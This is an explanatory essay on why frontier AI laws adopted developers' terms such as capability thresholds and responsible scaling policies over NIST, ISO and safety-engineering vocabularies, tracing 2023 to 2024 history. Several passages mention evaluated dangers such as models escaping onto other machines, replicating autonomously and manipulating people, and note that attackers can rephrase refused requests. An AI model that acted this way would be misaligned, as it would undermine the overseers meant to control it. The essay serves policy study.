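# Why Frontier AI Laws Use Developers' Terms Rather Than Those of Standards Bodies and Safety Engineers

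## The vocabularies available when lawmakers began work in 2023

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, such as the large language models behind ChatGPT and Claude. Laws specific to these models are recent. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, both from 2025, require developers of the largest models (usually those trained with more than 10^26 computing operations) to publish a safety framework. The framework sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities and ties safeguards to them. The European Union does much the same through a code of practice under its AI Act.

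AI companies worked out this scheme in their own policies during 2023. By then, standards bodies had their own guidance on AI risk, and engineers in aviation and nuclear power had decades of practice in deciding how safe is safe enough. Lawmakers most likely adopted the companies' terms because the companies published the first rules specific to frontier models, and governments endorsed the approach at international summits before any standards body had finished an equivalent. Lawmakers kept the older vocabularies, but mostly as guidance for developers to take into account when they write their own frameworks. This explanation is based on the order of events, which is also consistent with companies having pressed for rules they had already written.

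### Three vocabularies

The developer vocabulary comes from company safety policies. Its central term is the capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability at which a model requires stated safeguards. To learn whether a model has reached a threshold, the company runs dangerous-capability evaluations, which test whether the model can do something that would enable severe harm. A frontier safety framework is the document that sets out the thresholds and the promised responses. Anthropic published the first in 2023, calling it a responsible scaling policy (RSP).

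METR, a nonprofit that tests models for dangerous abilities, summarizes what these documents share in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. Companies commit to test whether a model is approaching a threshold. If it is, they protect the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) against theft and add measures against misuse to the deployed product. They also name conditions under which they would halt development or deployment. The developer is responsible for all of these steps, which concern one model at a time, and it normally decides for itself whether the model has crossed the threshold.

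The standards vocabulary comes from bodies such as the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency that sets no binding rules for industry, and the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), which publish many standards jointly. It is written for organisations that build, buy or use AI. *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (Ziosi, Gealy et al., 2025) compares company frameworks with ISO's risk documents and describes the usual sequence. An organisation first sets the scope of the exercise and its risk criteria, which it uses to judge whether a risk matters, normally by likelihood and severity. It then identifies and analyses risks, compares the results with the criteria and treats any that exceed them. Risk treatment covers any measure that changes the risk, such as removing its source or making it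 less likely. Companies call roughly the same measures mitigations or safeguards.

AI developers and standards bodies use some of the same words differently. In a developer's policy, an evaluation is a test of a model, while in ISO usage, risk evaluation is the step after risk analysis, when an organisation compares the results with its criteria. A bill that used "evaluation" without defining it could have been read either way.

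Safety engineers' vocabulary is used in industries where failures can kill people. A hazard is a source of potential harm. In a hazard analysis, engineers search systematically for the ways a system can cause harm before they decide what controls it needs. They list the hazards, the chain of events that leads from each one to an injury or a disaster, and the points where a control could break that chain. Fault tree analysis, for instance, starts from the accident and works backwards to the combinations of failures that could produce it.

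A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The operator or manufacturer makes the argument, usually to a regulator, and so bears the burden of proof. *Affirmative safety* (Wasil, Clymer and colleagues, 2024) proposed the same arrangement for advanced AI, in which regulators would set the acceptable level of risk and developers would have to show that they stay below it. Established industries often express that level as a number. American regulators expect a nuclear reactor design to show that core damage would occur less than once in 10,000 years. In aviation the limit for catastrophic failures is one per billion flight-hours, which Ziosi and colleagues convert to about one in 114,000 years of continuous flying.

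Standards and safety engineering overlap, and separating them is partly a matter of convenience. ISO and IEC publish guidance on product safety and fault trees, and the ISO standard for medical devices defines risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity, much as safety engineers do. The general standard, ISO 31000, defines risk more loosely, as the "effect of uncertainty on objectives", which also covers business risks such as missing a sales target.

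### The NIST framework and the ISO/IEC management standard

The most prominent AI text in the standards vocabulary is NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023). It is voluntary, and NIST wrote it for organisations of any size in any sector. Its core has four functions, divided into 19 categories and 72 subcategories.

Govern covers who in the organisation answers for AI risk, what policies staff follow, how much risk the leadership will tolerate and how the organisation deals with suppliers. It applies throughout the other three functions. Under Map, the organisation describes a particular system and its setting, including its purpose, its users, the laws that apply and the good or bad effects it might have. NIST intends this work to support a first decision on whether to build or deploy the system. Measure covers testing, before deployment and regularly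 afterwards, against the characteristics that NIST associates with trustworthy AI, including safety, security, privacy and fairness. Under Manage, the organisation ranks the risks it has found and can reduce, transfer, avoid or accept each one.

NIST phrases the subcategories as outcomes ("Organizational risk tolerances are determined and documented"), leaves the method open, and warns that they are not a checklist. This makes it hard to say what compliance would mean. The law firm Baker McKenzie offers one answer in *The growing importance of the NIST AI Risk Management Framework*, which suggests that a company go through every action in NIST's companion Playbook, record whether each is relevant and why, list what it does about the relevant ones, and plan for the gaps. A company that does this has a thorough record of its decisions, but those decisions may still be bad.

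ISO/IEC 42001, which appeared in December 2023, is a management-system standard. It covers the policies, roles and routines through which an organisation pursues a goal, in this case the responsible handling of AI. Ziosi and colleagues write that such standards govern how an organisation runs its processes overall, and that managing risk is only one component. An outside auditor can certify a firm against ISO/IEC 42001. A customer can conclude from the certificate that the firm has objectives, assigns responsibility for them and checks its own work, but not that any given model is safe, because the auditor certifies the organisation.

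### One risk written six ways

Suppose a company worries that its general-purpose model might help a novice with no laboratory training make a dangerous pathogen. The table shows how the company would state this worry in each form. The wordings are illustrations, and no company or standards body has adopted them.

| Form | The pathogen risk in that form |
|---|---|
| Capability threshold | If the model can give a novice substantial help in making a dangerous pathogen, the company will apply its stricter security and deployment safeguards before release, and will hold the model back if it cannot. |
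| NIST AI RMF entries | MAP 1.1: the purpose is general assistance to the public; possible negative impacts include help to a novice who wants a pathogen. MAP 5.1: likelihood low, magnitude very high, with the basis for both. MEASURE 2.6: results of safety tests, and whether the remaining risk is within the company's tolerance. MANAGE 1.1: the decision whether development or deployment should proceed. |
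| ISO/IEC 42001 audit question | Can the company show that it has a process for assessing risks of this kind, that it applied the process to this model, and that someone with the authority to do so approved the outcome? |
| Hazard with its controls | Hazard: the model supplies knowledge that a malicious novice lacks. Controls: filtering of training data, refusal training, automatic screening of conversations, account bans, protection of the weights. |
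| Top claim of a safety case | With its present safeguards, and offered only through the company's own service, the model does not raise the risk of a novice making a pathogen above an acceptable level. |
| Numerical risk criterion | The probability that the model contributes to a deliberate release killing more than 1,000 people must stay below 1 in 100,000 per year (illustrative figures). |

The threshold is the easiest to act on. A company can put biology questions to a model, or watch volunteers use it, and compare the result with the threshold. But "substantial help" needs a baseline, and developers use several. The 2026 review *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al.) lists human performance, earlier states of the world, the company's previous model and competitors' models. If a company compares each model only with its previous one and accepts a small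 increase in risk each time, the total risk can rise a long way without any single release looking alarming. The threshold also leaves out the likelihood of harm, which depends on, for example, how many people are trying to make a pathogen and what else stands in their way. A model that only vetted laboratories can use and one that anybody can download may have the same ability but pose very different risks.

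The AI RMF entries do include likelihood, and they end in a decision, but they don't set a standard for making it. NIST states that the framework does not prescribe risk tolerance, and where no guideline exists it advises organisations to define a reasonable tolerance themselves. Two companies could fill in the same four entries honestly, with the same test results, and reach opposite decisions about releasing the model. The entry under MEASURE 2.6 doesn't specify a test for biological danger either.

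The gap is wider for the audit question. A company could satisfy an auditor because its process worked as designed, even though its executives knowingly accepted a serious risk. The question is still worth asking, because a threshold in a policy is of little use if nobody at the company is responsible for checking it.

Hazard analysis adds a description of how the model could lead to harm. Tracing that route soon turns up controls beyond the developer's reach, such as the screening of orders by companies that sell synthetic DNA. The analyst cannot tell from the resulting list alone whether the controls are enough or whether every hazard has been included. People who mean harm are a further difficulty because, unlike a valve, they can look for ways around the safety system, for example by rephrasing a request the model has refused. ISO and IEC have detailed documents on techniques of this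 kind, but Ziosi and colleagues found that researchers had done little to explore whether the techniques carry over to frontier AI.

A safety case would require the company to argue for its claim. The company might support that claim with smaller ones: that novices with access to the model did little better in a trial than novices without it, that the safeguards withstood determined attackers, and that staff would notice misuse and stop it. Each needs evidence, and a regulator could challenge any of them. Wasil and colleagues sort the evidence into what a model does, what goes on inside it and how the developer trained it. They acknowledge that research into the inside of models had not yet produced findings that would add much to such an argument. The claim holds only for the stated deployment, so a company that later published the weights would need a new case. The argument also depends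 on the meaning of "acceptable", which the company cannot define alone if the exercise is to mean anything.

The numerical criterion supplies that definition. Its figure of 1 in 100,000 is close to one that Wasil and colleagues give as an example of what a regulator might choose for biological weapons. They say they offer their thresholds only as illustrations. Nobody can apply such a figure without knowing whether it is per year, per model or over a model's whole life; the table assumes per year. They also need a way to estimate the probability. Nuclear engineers can calculate how often core damage should occur without waiting for accidents, because they understand how the plant works and have measured how often pumps and valves fail. In 2023 there was no comparable record for novices attempting an attack with a chatbot's help, and no agreed model of how the attack would unfold. A company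 could have reported almost any probability, and an inspector would have had trouble proving it wrong.

These forms can work together. A safety case needs a criterion for its top claim and a hazard analysis to show that it has covered the ways things can go wrong. Ziosi and colleagues' 2026 review describes capability thresholds as a proxy for risk, used where a direct estimate of likelihood and severity is missing. For someone drafting a bill in 2023, though, the capability threshold had a practical advantage because it tied a consequence for a model to a test that the developer could already run on it. The numerical criterion had a consequence but no reliable test, and the AI RMF left the organisation to connect tests to consequences.

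### What existed in early 2023

Congress called for the NIST framework in the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020, which became law as part of the annual defence bill. Under the act's text, published on govinfo, NIST's director had to work towards a voluntary risk management framework for trustworthy AI within two years of 1 January 2021. The framework was to identify standards, practices and procedures for building trustworthy systems, assessing them and mitigating their risks. It was also to establish common definitions for aspects of trustworthiness, such as explainability.

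NIST took 18 months to draft its AI risk management framework and received about 400 sets of formal comments from more than 240 organisations. It held a workshop in October 2021, as the trade publication MeriTalk reported, and released a first draft in March 2022. A second draft followed about five months before the final version, which came out on 26 January 2023. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *NIST Releases Final Risk Management Framework for Developing Trustworthy AI* (2023) points out that work started well before generative AI made headlines. ChatGPT appeared at the end of November 2022, after both drafts and less than two months before the final text.

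NIST's staff knew about the problem. An appendix to the framework lists things that earlier guidance could not do, one of which is to "confront the challenging risks related to generative AI". Another passage mentions that it is difficult to predict how large pre-trained models will fail. The appendix explains why a new framework was necessary but contains little on what a developer of such a model should do.

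ISO and IEC were at a similar stage. They published ISO/IEC 23894, which adapts the general risk management standard ISO 31000 to AI, in early 2023, and ISO/IEC 42001 that December. According to the 2026 review by Ziosi and colleagues, both standards mainly address narrow AI, meaning systems for a particular task, and were largely developed before general-purpose models arrived. Revision is also slow, with ISO reviewing its standards every five years and IEC every three to twelve.

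A lawmaker looking for something to adopt in 2023 would have found a respectable general framework and very little detail. Ee, O'Brien and colleagues reached that judgement in *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks*, published in October 2023. They thought an approach based on the NIST framework was the most ready for frontier developers to use, partly because other researchers had begun extending it to catastrophic risks. But they wanted a catalogue of specific measures to go with it. NIST has one for cybersecurity, with about 1,000 controls in 20 families, and nothing equivalent existed for AI. They suggested that NIST or an industry body should write it.

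Version 1.0 of the framework was still current in 2026, with a revision in progress. NIST links that revision to the AI Action Plan of July 2025, in which the White House told the agency to remove references to misinformation; diversity, equity and inclusion; and climate change. None of those instructions concerns thresholds for dangerous capabilities.

### Intended use, and the option of stopping

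The standards vocabulary was awkward for frontier models partly because the standards were published slowly, and partly because risk assessment under them starts with what a system is for. NIST adopts ISO's definition of validation, which is confirming with objective evidence that a system meets the requirements "for a specific intended use or application". An organisation that follows these texts therefore writes down the purpose, the users and the setting before it looks for risks.

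This is sensible for most products. The maker of an insulin pump can name the patient, the drug and the range of doses, and an engineer can then ask what happens if the pump delivers too much. The same goes for much of the AI that the standards were written for, such as a program that ranks job applicants, because you can tell from its purpose whom it could hurt. NIST applies the same reasoning in its profiles, which are versions of the framework fitted to one setting. Its first examples were hiring and fair housing, and it still uses the method. NIST's web page *AI Risk Management Framework* announces an April 2026 concept note for a profile on critical infrastructure.

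A general-purpose model has no such starting point. Its developer may intend "general assistance", which excludes almost nothing, and the same model may summarise contracts for one customer and answer virology questions for another. Many of the people who decide how it is used work for other firms. In a 2025 comparison, Ziosi and colleagues concluded that it remains uncertain how developers of these models should establish scope and context. Under ISO/IEC 42001, an organisation also works out its role, for example whether it is a producer, provider or customer of AI, but a large technology company may hold several of these roles at once for a single model.

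The developer vocabulary avoids the difficulty because a capability belongs to the model however it is used. A model that can walk a novice through making a pathogen has that ability in a law firm as well as in a university. This is an advantage for a rule that has to apply before release, when nobody knows who the users will be. But the vocabulary leaves out context, such as the access and safeguards in the pathogen example, which change the risk without changing the ability.

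Safety standards, however, have long required attention to reasonably foreseeable misuse as well as intended use. NIST foresaw profiles for large language models and later wrote one for generative AI. It also lists anticipating risks beyond intended use among the benefits of its Map function, and a developer who took this advice seriously would identify the pathogen risk. But few methods existed for finding the possible misuses of a system with so many uses, and Ziosi and colleagues still called such methods immature in their 2026 review.

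The standards vocabulary also covered the most drastic response, which is to stop development and deployment. In its section on setting priorities, NIST says that when an organisation's system presents unacceptable levels of risk, "development and deployment should cease in a safe manner" until the organisation can sufficiently manage the risks. Its examples are cases where significant harm is imminent, where severe harm is already happening, or where "catastrophic risks are present". NIST published this about eight months before Anthropic published its first scaling policy. On its face, it goes as far as the halting conditions in the company documents, since it covers development as well as release.

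The sentence lacks a trigger. NIST does not define a catastrophic risk or explain when one counts as present, and the framework leaves each organisation to rank its own risks. In the pathogen example, a company would have had to decide whether a model presents a catastrophic risk if it helps a novice a little, or only if it helps a lot, and then whether to follow advice that it was free to ignore. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on extreme risks from technology, told NIST in comments during the drafting that the framework should deal with scenarios that could be catastrophic or even existential for society. After the White House issued an executive order on AI in October 2023, the institute wrote to NIST again, complaining that the framework lacked guidance on how much risk is tolerable. By then companies had begun to publish their own thresholds.

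## How developers wrote the first rules specific to frontier AI, 2023

The companies' thresholds grew out of research on how to test models. In May 2023, Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues proposed in *Model evaluation for extreme risks* that developers test general-purpose models for the ability to cause extreme harm and the propensity to do so. They called the tests of ability "dangerous capability evaluations." They counted harm as extreme if, for example, it caused tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Developers already tested models for bias, toxicity and truthfulness, but very few existing tests addressed harm on that scale.

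Shevlane and colleagues' table lists nine dangerous capabilities, including breaking into computer systems, helping to build weapons, manipulating people, and escaping onto other machines and paying for the computing power to keep running. They meant tests for these capabilities to complement the draft EU AI Act and similar initiatives, which looked at uses. As a rule of thumb, they suggested treating a model as highly dangerous if its abilities would suffice for extreme harm, assuming that somebody misuses it or that it misbehaves by itself. Like the companies' later thresholds, this rule sets aside the likelihood of misuse. Developers would still feed the test results into a risk assessment and use that assessment to decide on training and deployment.

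Thirteen of the 21 authors worked at Google DeepMind, OpenAI or Anthropic, ten of them at DeepMind. The rest came from universities, policy institutes and the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that was already testing companies' models.

### Who defined "frontier AI"

In July, Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), in *Frontier AI Regulation*, introduced "frontier AI" as their own term. They defined it as highly capable foundation models (models trained on broad data and adaptable to many tasks) that could have capabilities dangerous enough to pose severe risks to public safety. The definition was more clearly theirs than the term, since Shevlane and colleagues had already written about "frontier AI developers" in May. That earlier paper loosely defined the frontier as models that match or exceed the best existing ones and differ from them in scale, design or behaviour. The July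 definition added the possibility of danger, so whether a model counts as frontier AI depends partly on what it might do.

Anderljung and colleagues explain in a footnote that they avoided the term "general-purpose AI" because the EU AI Act and other legislation already used it, and they wanted a narrower class. They suggested that regulators could at first identify frontier models by the amount of computation used in training. They gave a figure of 10^26 operations, which was probably more than any model had used until then, and US state laws later adopted the same number. They warned, though, that their definition was not precise enough for regulation.

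Eight of the 24 authors, including three of the six lead authors, listed an AI company as an affiliation, and a ninth did the work as a contractor for OpenAI. Seven of them had also co-written the May paper. No author of either paper listed a standards body as an affiliation.

Anderljung and colleagues nevertheless gave standards an important place in their plan. Developers would first try out safety practices with academics and civil society. Good practices would then become national and international standards, which governments could eventually make legal requirements. They called standards for the most advanced models "nascent", and mentioned the NIST framework and the EU's request to its own standards organisations as work in progress. They considered self-regulation a useful first step but too weak alone, and they discussed government licences for the riskiest models. They also worried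 that early regulation could lock in immature methods, and asked for regulators to update the rules regularly.

### From voluntary commitments to scaling policies

On 21 July 2023 the White House announced voluntary commitments from seven AI companies, among them Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. The companies promised, for instance, to test whether their models could replicate themselves, and to treat model weights as core intellectual property, protecting them from hackers and insiders. They did not promise any particular response if a test went badly. Later that month Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, a trade group for safety research and good practice, with the new term "frontier" in its name.

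Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2023) took effect on 19 September. Its lowest tier with real obligations applied to models already on the market and, as the company acknowledged, overlapped substantially with the White House commitments. That tier required measures such as published descriptions of each model, rules on acceptable use and ways to report harmful output. The policy went beyond the commitments by setting conditions under which Anthropic would stop training more capable models.

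Anthropic was the first company to publish such a policy, but its announcement credited METR with "originating and spearheading" the framework. METR was then called ARC Evals and was part of the Alignment Research Center. It published its own account, *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023), a week after Anthropic's policy. METR attributed much of the intellectual content to Paul Christiano of the Alignment Research Center, and thanked Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, and Chris Painter for help with framing and language. METR defined an RSP as a policy specifying what level of AI capability a developer can handle safely with its current protective measures, and when it would be too dangerous to continue deploying or scaling up until those measures improve.

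Politicians quickly picked up the phrase "responsible scaling". METR, which had been consulting several parties about RSPs, cites discussions of responsible scaling by a California state senator and by Michelle Donelan, the British technology secretary. In mid-October Anthropic was still the only company with a policy of this kind. OpenAI followed in December with its Preparedness Framework, which scored models from low to critical in four areas: cybersecurity, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion and autonomy. OpenAI would not deploy a model that still scored high after safeguards, or further develop one that still scored critical. OpenAI did not use the name "scaling policy", and the broader label "safety framework" spread with companies' commitments at the Seoul summit in 2024.

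Calling these terms "developer vocabulary" is therefore only partly accurate. Company staff were most of the authors on the May paper that set out dangerous capabilities, and a third of those on the July paper that defined frontier AI. "Scaling policy" came from a nonprofit. "Capability threshold" is the most likely to be a company's own term, since Anthropic's 2023 policy used "AI capability thresholds" while METR wrote of limits. Anthropic made Capability Threshold a defined term in a later version of the policy.

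The outsiders had ties to the companies, however. METR's staff had tested an earlier Anthropic model for autonomous abilities and gave what Anthropic called substantial advice on the policy. Christiano co-wrote the May paper, and Anderljung and colleagues thank Karnofsky and Shevlane for comments on theirs. More accurately, a small community of people worried about extreme risks, only some of them company employees, produced the vocabulary, and the companies were the first to use it in commitments about their own conduct. This makes it less likely that firms simply invented terms to suit themselves, though they may still have preferred these terms to others because they could accept the consequences.

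### How Anthropic's first policy worked

Anthropic limited the policy to catastrophic risks, meaning thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage that a model directly causes and that would not have happened without it. It sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), loosely based on the US government's biosafety levels for handling dangerous biological materials. Laboratories have to contain more dangerous organisms more strictly, and Anthropic proposed to do the same with more dangerous models.

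ASL-1 was for models that obviously pose no catastrophic risk, such as a chess program. Anthropic put Claude 2, its best model at the time, in ASL-2, because such models showed early signs of dangerous abilities but were too unreliable to be much use to an attacker. Anthropic noted that the analogy with biosafety levels was imperfect, because the highest of those levels apply to existing pathogens, while the higher ASLs were for systems that nobody had built. It therefore defined only the levels up to ASL-3 and promised to define ASL-4 before training an ASL-3 model.

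A model would reach ASL-3 if it met either of two conditions. The first was that access to it would substantially increase the risk of deliberate catastrophic harm, compared with search engines and textbooks. Anthropic excluded other companies' language models from this baseline, reasoning that a competitor's dangerous product would not make its own acceptable. The second condition was an early ability to replicate without human help, which Anthropic defined as a 50% success rate on a set list of tasks. A model also reached ASL-3 if Anthropic could make it meet either condition through further training and better tools, for less than 1% of the original training cost. Anthropic disregarded trained refusals when assessing a model, since a thief could probably remove them for less than that.

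To find out whether a model was nearing dangerous capabilities, Anthropic promised to run tests after every fourfold increase in effective compute, which measures computing power adjusted for better training methods. It would also test every three months, in case new tools or techniques had made an existing model more capable. Anthropic set the tests to trigger early, leaving a margin of about six times effective compute before the level it considered dangerous. Because this margin is wider than the fourfold interval, a model that only just passes one round should be tested again before it becomes dangerous. But this depends on placing the trigger correctly, and Anthropic conceded that nobody could yet establish an upper limit on what a generative model can do.

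Before training an ASL-3 model, Anthropic would have to secure its weights well enough that criminals and terrorists were unlikely to steal them and states could do so only at significant expense. Before deploying the model, even inside the company, Anthropic would have to confirm that leading experts had failed to extract dangerous help after trying for many dozens of hours on each subject. Anthropic also promised to detect misuse automatically and store conversations for at least 30 days.

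If a test gave a warning and the security measures were ready, Anthropic would switch them on and continue training. If they were not ready, it would pause training and analyse the model more closely. If it decided that the test had been too sensitive, it could write a better one, amend the policy and resume. If the model was close to ASL-3, training would stay paused until the measures were in place. If the model had already passed the threshold, staff would lock down the weights at once, and the company's leadership would consider deleting them. Anthropic said it would plan its finances so that it could afford a pause.

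In this scheme the company analyses the risk after the test, mainly to check for a false alarm, whereas Shevlane and colleagues had put a risk assessment between every test and every decision. The shorter process lets the company act sooner and gives the test more weight in the decision.

### Why the form suits a statute

Anthropic's policy is essentially a promise that if a test shows a model has a certain ability, the developer will have certain safeguards in place before going on. This promise already has the parts of a legal duty, namely an actor (the developer), a trigger (the test result) and an act (adding the safeguards or stopping). A legislator could change "we commit to" into "a developer shall" and add a penalty. An inspector could then ask fairly simple questions, such as whether the company ran the test on time, what the result was, and whether it released the model anyway.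 The company's own records should answer them.

The form also had political advantages. METR hoped it would appeal both to people who wanted a moratorium on AI development and to people who thought it too early to worry, because development would stop only if dangerous abilities appeared. Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher who had helped draft the policy, argued in *RSPs are pauses done right* (2023) that it was easier to accept because its strictest conditions apply to future models, and companies and governments give up possible future profits more readily than present ones. He also thought that governments are good at dealing with an industry in which most firms have accepted a safety standard and a few are continuing without one.

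Hubinger hoped governments would base what he called "hard regulation" on company policies, and he wanted the official version to be stricter. Anthropic said in its announcement that it hoped to give policymakers "useful inspiration". METR was more guarded. In a passage it revised on 26 October, after some readers feared it was offering RSPs as a substitute for regulation, it wrote that it had designed them as a first step for companies, not policymakers. In the longer term it still planned for rules based on dangerous-capability evaluations, with company policies as the testbed, and it expected outsiders to ask for higher safety standards than the companies had set themselves.

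A company policy still lacked several things that a law needs. Anthropic itself decided whether a test had been too cautious, and its board could change the policy after consulting a trust that the company had set up. The trigger for misuse was a "substantial" increase in risk, and a court might read "substantial" in several ways. A legislature could settle these points itself, or require each company to publish and follow a policy, which would leave most of the wording to the company. Regulators could also ask for something other than capability tests. *From Principles to Rules* (2024) lists estimating the impact and likelihood of key risks, alongside evaluating models for dangerous capabilities, as an example of a risk assessment they could require from frontier developers.

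### The objection from risk management

Siméon Campos thought companies should have started with those likelihoods. He had spent about ten months working on AI standards in European and ISO/IEC committees and had been studying the safety rules of dangerous industries, especially nuclear power. His *Responsible Scaling Policies Are Risk Management Done Wrong*, published on 25 October 2023, compared METR's five components of a good policy with the general risk standard, ISO 31000.

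| METR's component | Closest step in ISO 31000 | What Campos found missing |
|---|---|---|
| Limits: observations that would make further scaling unsafe | Setting risk criteria | A scale of likelihood, and with it an argument that models below the limit are safe |
| Protections and evaluation: necessary safeguards, and tests that give early warning | Risk analysis and risk evaluation | A systematic search for risks, including those from several capabilities acting together |
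| Response: readiness to pause | Risk treatment | A stated level of risk that the safeguards have to achieve |
| Accountability: outside scrutiny, and orderly changes to the policy | Monitoring, review and reporting | Little, although ISO encourages reporting to the people affected, and Anthropic planned to publish results only after deployment |

Campos's main complaint was about likelihood. Anthropic had written that an ASL-3 model was "unlikely" to survive by itself in the outside world. Campos pointed out that this could mean one chance in ten or one in a thousand, an enormous difference when the outcome is a catastrophe. He objected similarly to one of METR's example limits, a model that would let most people with a life sciences degree match a specialist at developing a bioweapon. Without a criterion for the risk itself, such as the probability of killing a given share of humanity,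 he saw no way to tell whether it would be acceptable if only a tenth of them could do so.

The criticism is fair about likelihood, because Anthropic did not say how probable a catastrophe would have to be before it stopped. It is weaker about severity, because Anthropic did say how much harm counts as a catastrophe. The October 2024 rewrite, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024), describes the aim as keeping risks "below acceptable levels", which is the language of the standards Campos was defending.

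Campos also objected that the policies contain no procedure for finding risks that nobody has thought of. He wrote that engineers at Chernobyl had not believed the accident was possible. Anthropic designed its tests around two sources of catastrophe, misuse and autonomous replication, because it thought these dangers would arise first and it could design reasonable tests for them. It admitted that it did not expect them to be comprehensive. Choosing dangers this way is sensible for setting research priorities, but it cannot show that the total risk is small.

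Campos's third criticism concerned METR's suggestion that a company might continue scaling in some scenarios if it judged the risk from less careful competitors to be unacceptable and had exhausted other remedies, including pressing for regulation. The company would have to tell its employees, its board and the authorities that its scaling was no longer safe. Campos called this the "white knight clause" and argued that any developer could invoke it, because every developer considers itself one of the good ones. Anthropic's exception was narrower, as Campos acknowledged. It covered an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state scaling recklessly, and required consultation with governments.

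He answered the objection that nobody could calculate such probabilities for AI by saying that nuclear engineers had faced the same problem in the 1970s, with hardly any accidents to learn from, and had improved their estimates through practice. He proposed that forecasters and experts in AI and risk management estimate, for example, how likely a given state was to steal an ASL-3 model within a year. The estimates he had gathered himself were still only informal opinions from forecasters and safety researchers he knew, who put the yearly chance of human extinction from an ASL-3 system at several percent, and up to 5%. These estimates help explain why he found it misleading to call the policies responsible.

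Campos reported that most people in EU standardisation thought ISO 31000 and its AI-specific version weak, and that specialists from industries such as medical devices thought them extremely weak. He still argued that companies should begin with established risk management, use capability tests to monitor risks they had already identified, and add the useful detail that Anthropic and METR had worked out. He later helped develop such a scheme in *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025). In *Responsible Scaling*, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, also criticised Anthropic's policy and asked for verifiable risk thresholds. A 2026 review by Ziosi and colleagues still described frontier safety practices as often misaligned with established risk management.

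### What the defenders answered

Hubinger replied under Campos's post the next day. He agreed that the policies were insufficient, but said the real disagreement was over whether putting them into law early would make better regulation easier or harder to get later. He thought it would be easier, because AI's growing economic importance would keep giving legislators new chances to act. Campos expected dangerous systems soon and saw little time to revise a poor first law.

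A day before Campos wrote, Christiano had defended the policies in *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation* (2023). He valued Anthropic's policy because it tied concrete actions to concrete thresholds. He thought it well over 90% likely that its ASL-3 threshold would trigger before an irreversible catastrophe, but did not explain the figure. He conceded that the evaluations were "extremely rough and preliminary" and needed a clearer relationship to risk, that outsiders should oversee changes to the policy, and that "responsible scaling" might be the wrong name. He wrote that even if very good policies cut the danger tenfold, people could reasonably object to private companies imposing a 1% risk of extinction.

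Christiano argued that published policies would help governments regulate, because they could point to what companies already did to justify requirements. He said he had mostly argued for RSPs where the likely alternative was less action. One commenter replied that companies would lobby governments to adopt the companies' own framework instead of more comprehensive practices, and called this regulatory capture. Another commenter, on Hubinger's post, objected to letting developers decide when to end a pause, because competition would push them to end it early. That commenter wanted companies to show an outside body that further scaling was safe before they continued, which is close to the burden of proof in a safety case.

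Campos expected companies to push for the weak version. He thought policymakers would probably accept it, because the difference between strong and weak policies lay in details that nobody had quantified. He asked developers to call their policies "Voluntary Safety Commitments" and to state at the top that governments should not adopt them as public policy.

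## How the Bletchley and Seoul summits adopted company practice, 2023–2024

On 24 August 2023, nearly four weeks before Anthropic's policy took effect, the British government announced that it would host the first international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park. In the announcement, also published by Bletchley Park (2023), the government promised talks on "rapid, international action" at the frontier of the technology. The summit would open on 1 November, which gave officials about ten weeks to prepare something for participants to agree on.

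A summit cannot compel companies, so they had to accept its text voluntarily. Governments as different as those of the United States, China, Kenya and Rwanda also had to accept it, and many of them had no AI regulator. A text about what companies should do suited these governments because it required no new law or agency.

In *Introduction to the AI Safety Summit* (2023), the UK government set five objectives for the summit. One was to settle what measures individual organisations should take to make frontier AI safer. Another covered possible areas for research collaboration, including new standards. The government also welcomed work on voluntary measures that companies could adopt "at pace and on an interim basis" while understanding of the technology improved.

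Officials defined frontier AI as highly capable general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced ones of the day, and said they had built on definitions from "various civil society and corporate actors". Their definition is close to the loose one that Shevlane and colleagues had used in May, and leaves out the possibility of severe danger, which Anderljung and colleagues had included in theirs in July. A government could therefore use the term without agreeing that any particular model was dangerous.

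### The UK's list of emerging processes

In September 2023 Michelle Donelan, the UK technology secretary, asked leading companies to publish their safety policies. Seven did so by 27 October: Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. That day the government issued a companion document, *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023), to help readers judge what a good policy might look like. It describes the nine processes on which the government had asked the companies to report.

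The UK government listed responsible capability scaling first among its processes for frontier AI safety. It noted that the order did not reflect importance, but described scaling as a framework that includes the other processes. Six of those come from the voluntary commitments that many companies made and the White House announced in July 2023. They cover testing, reporting, security, ways for outsiders to report flaws, labels for AI-generated material, and research on risks. The government added two more, on misuse after release and on checking training data.

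Anthropic's policy had been in force for only 38 days when the government, in its press release *Leading frontier AI companies publish safety policies*, described capability scaling as something several firms were "already putting into action". This was an overstatement, because in mid-October Anthropic was still the only company with such a policy. The government also conceded in the release that nobody had yet established best practice for frontier AI safety.

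The government's version of scaling has the same structure as Anthropic's, with safeguards tied to thresholds and a readiness to pause. Developers would also share their risk assessments with governments and other companies, and accept outside checks.

The wording is closer to that of standards documents. The government wrote of "risk thresholds", which limit how much risk a developer will accept, and wanted developers to assess the residual risk, the risk left after safeguards. It suggested "risk acceptance criteria", which it said were standard in many other contexts. It gave the example of a company accepting a risk only after reducing it to a level "as low as reasonably practicable", a test British safety regulators have long applied.

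But the government then tied these risk thresholds to the dangerous capabilities a model could show, calling capabilities "the key driver of risk". It wanted thresholds specific enough that different observers with the same information would agree on whether a model had reached one. Its own example, a system that significantly increases the risk of cyberattacks or fraud, doesn't meet that requirement, since observers could disagree about what counts as significant.

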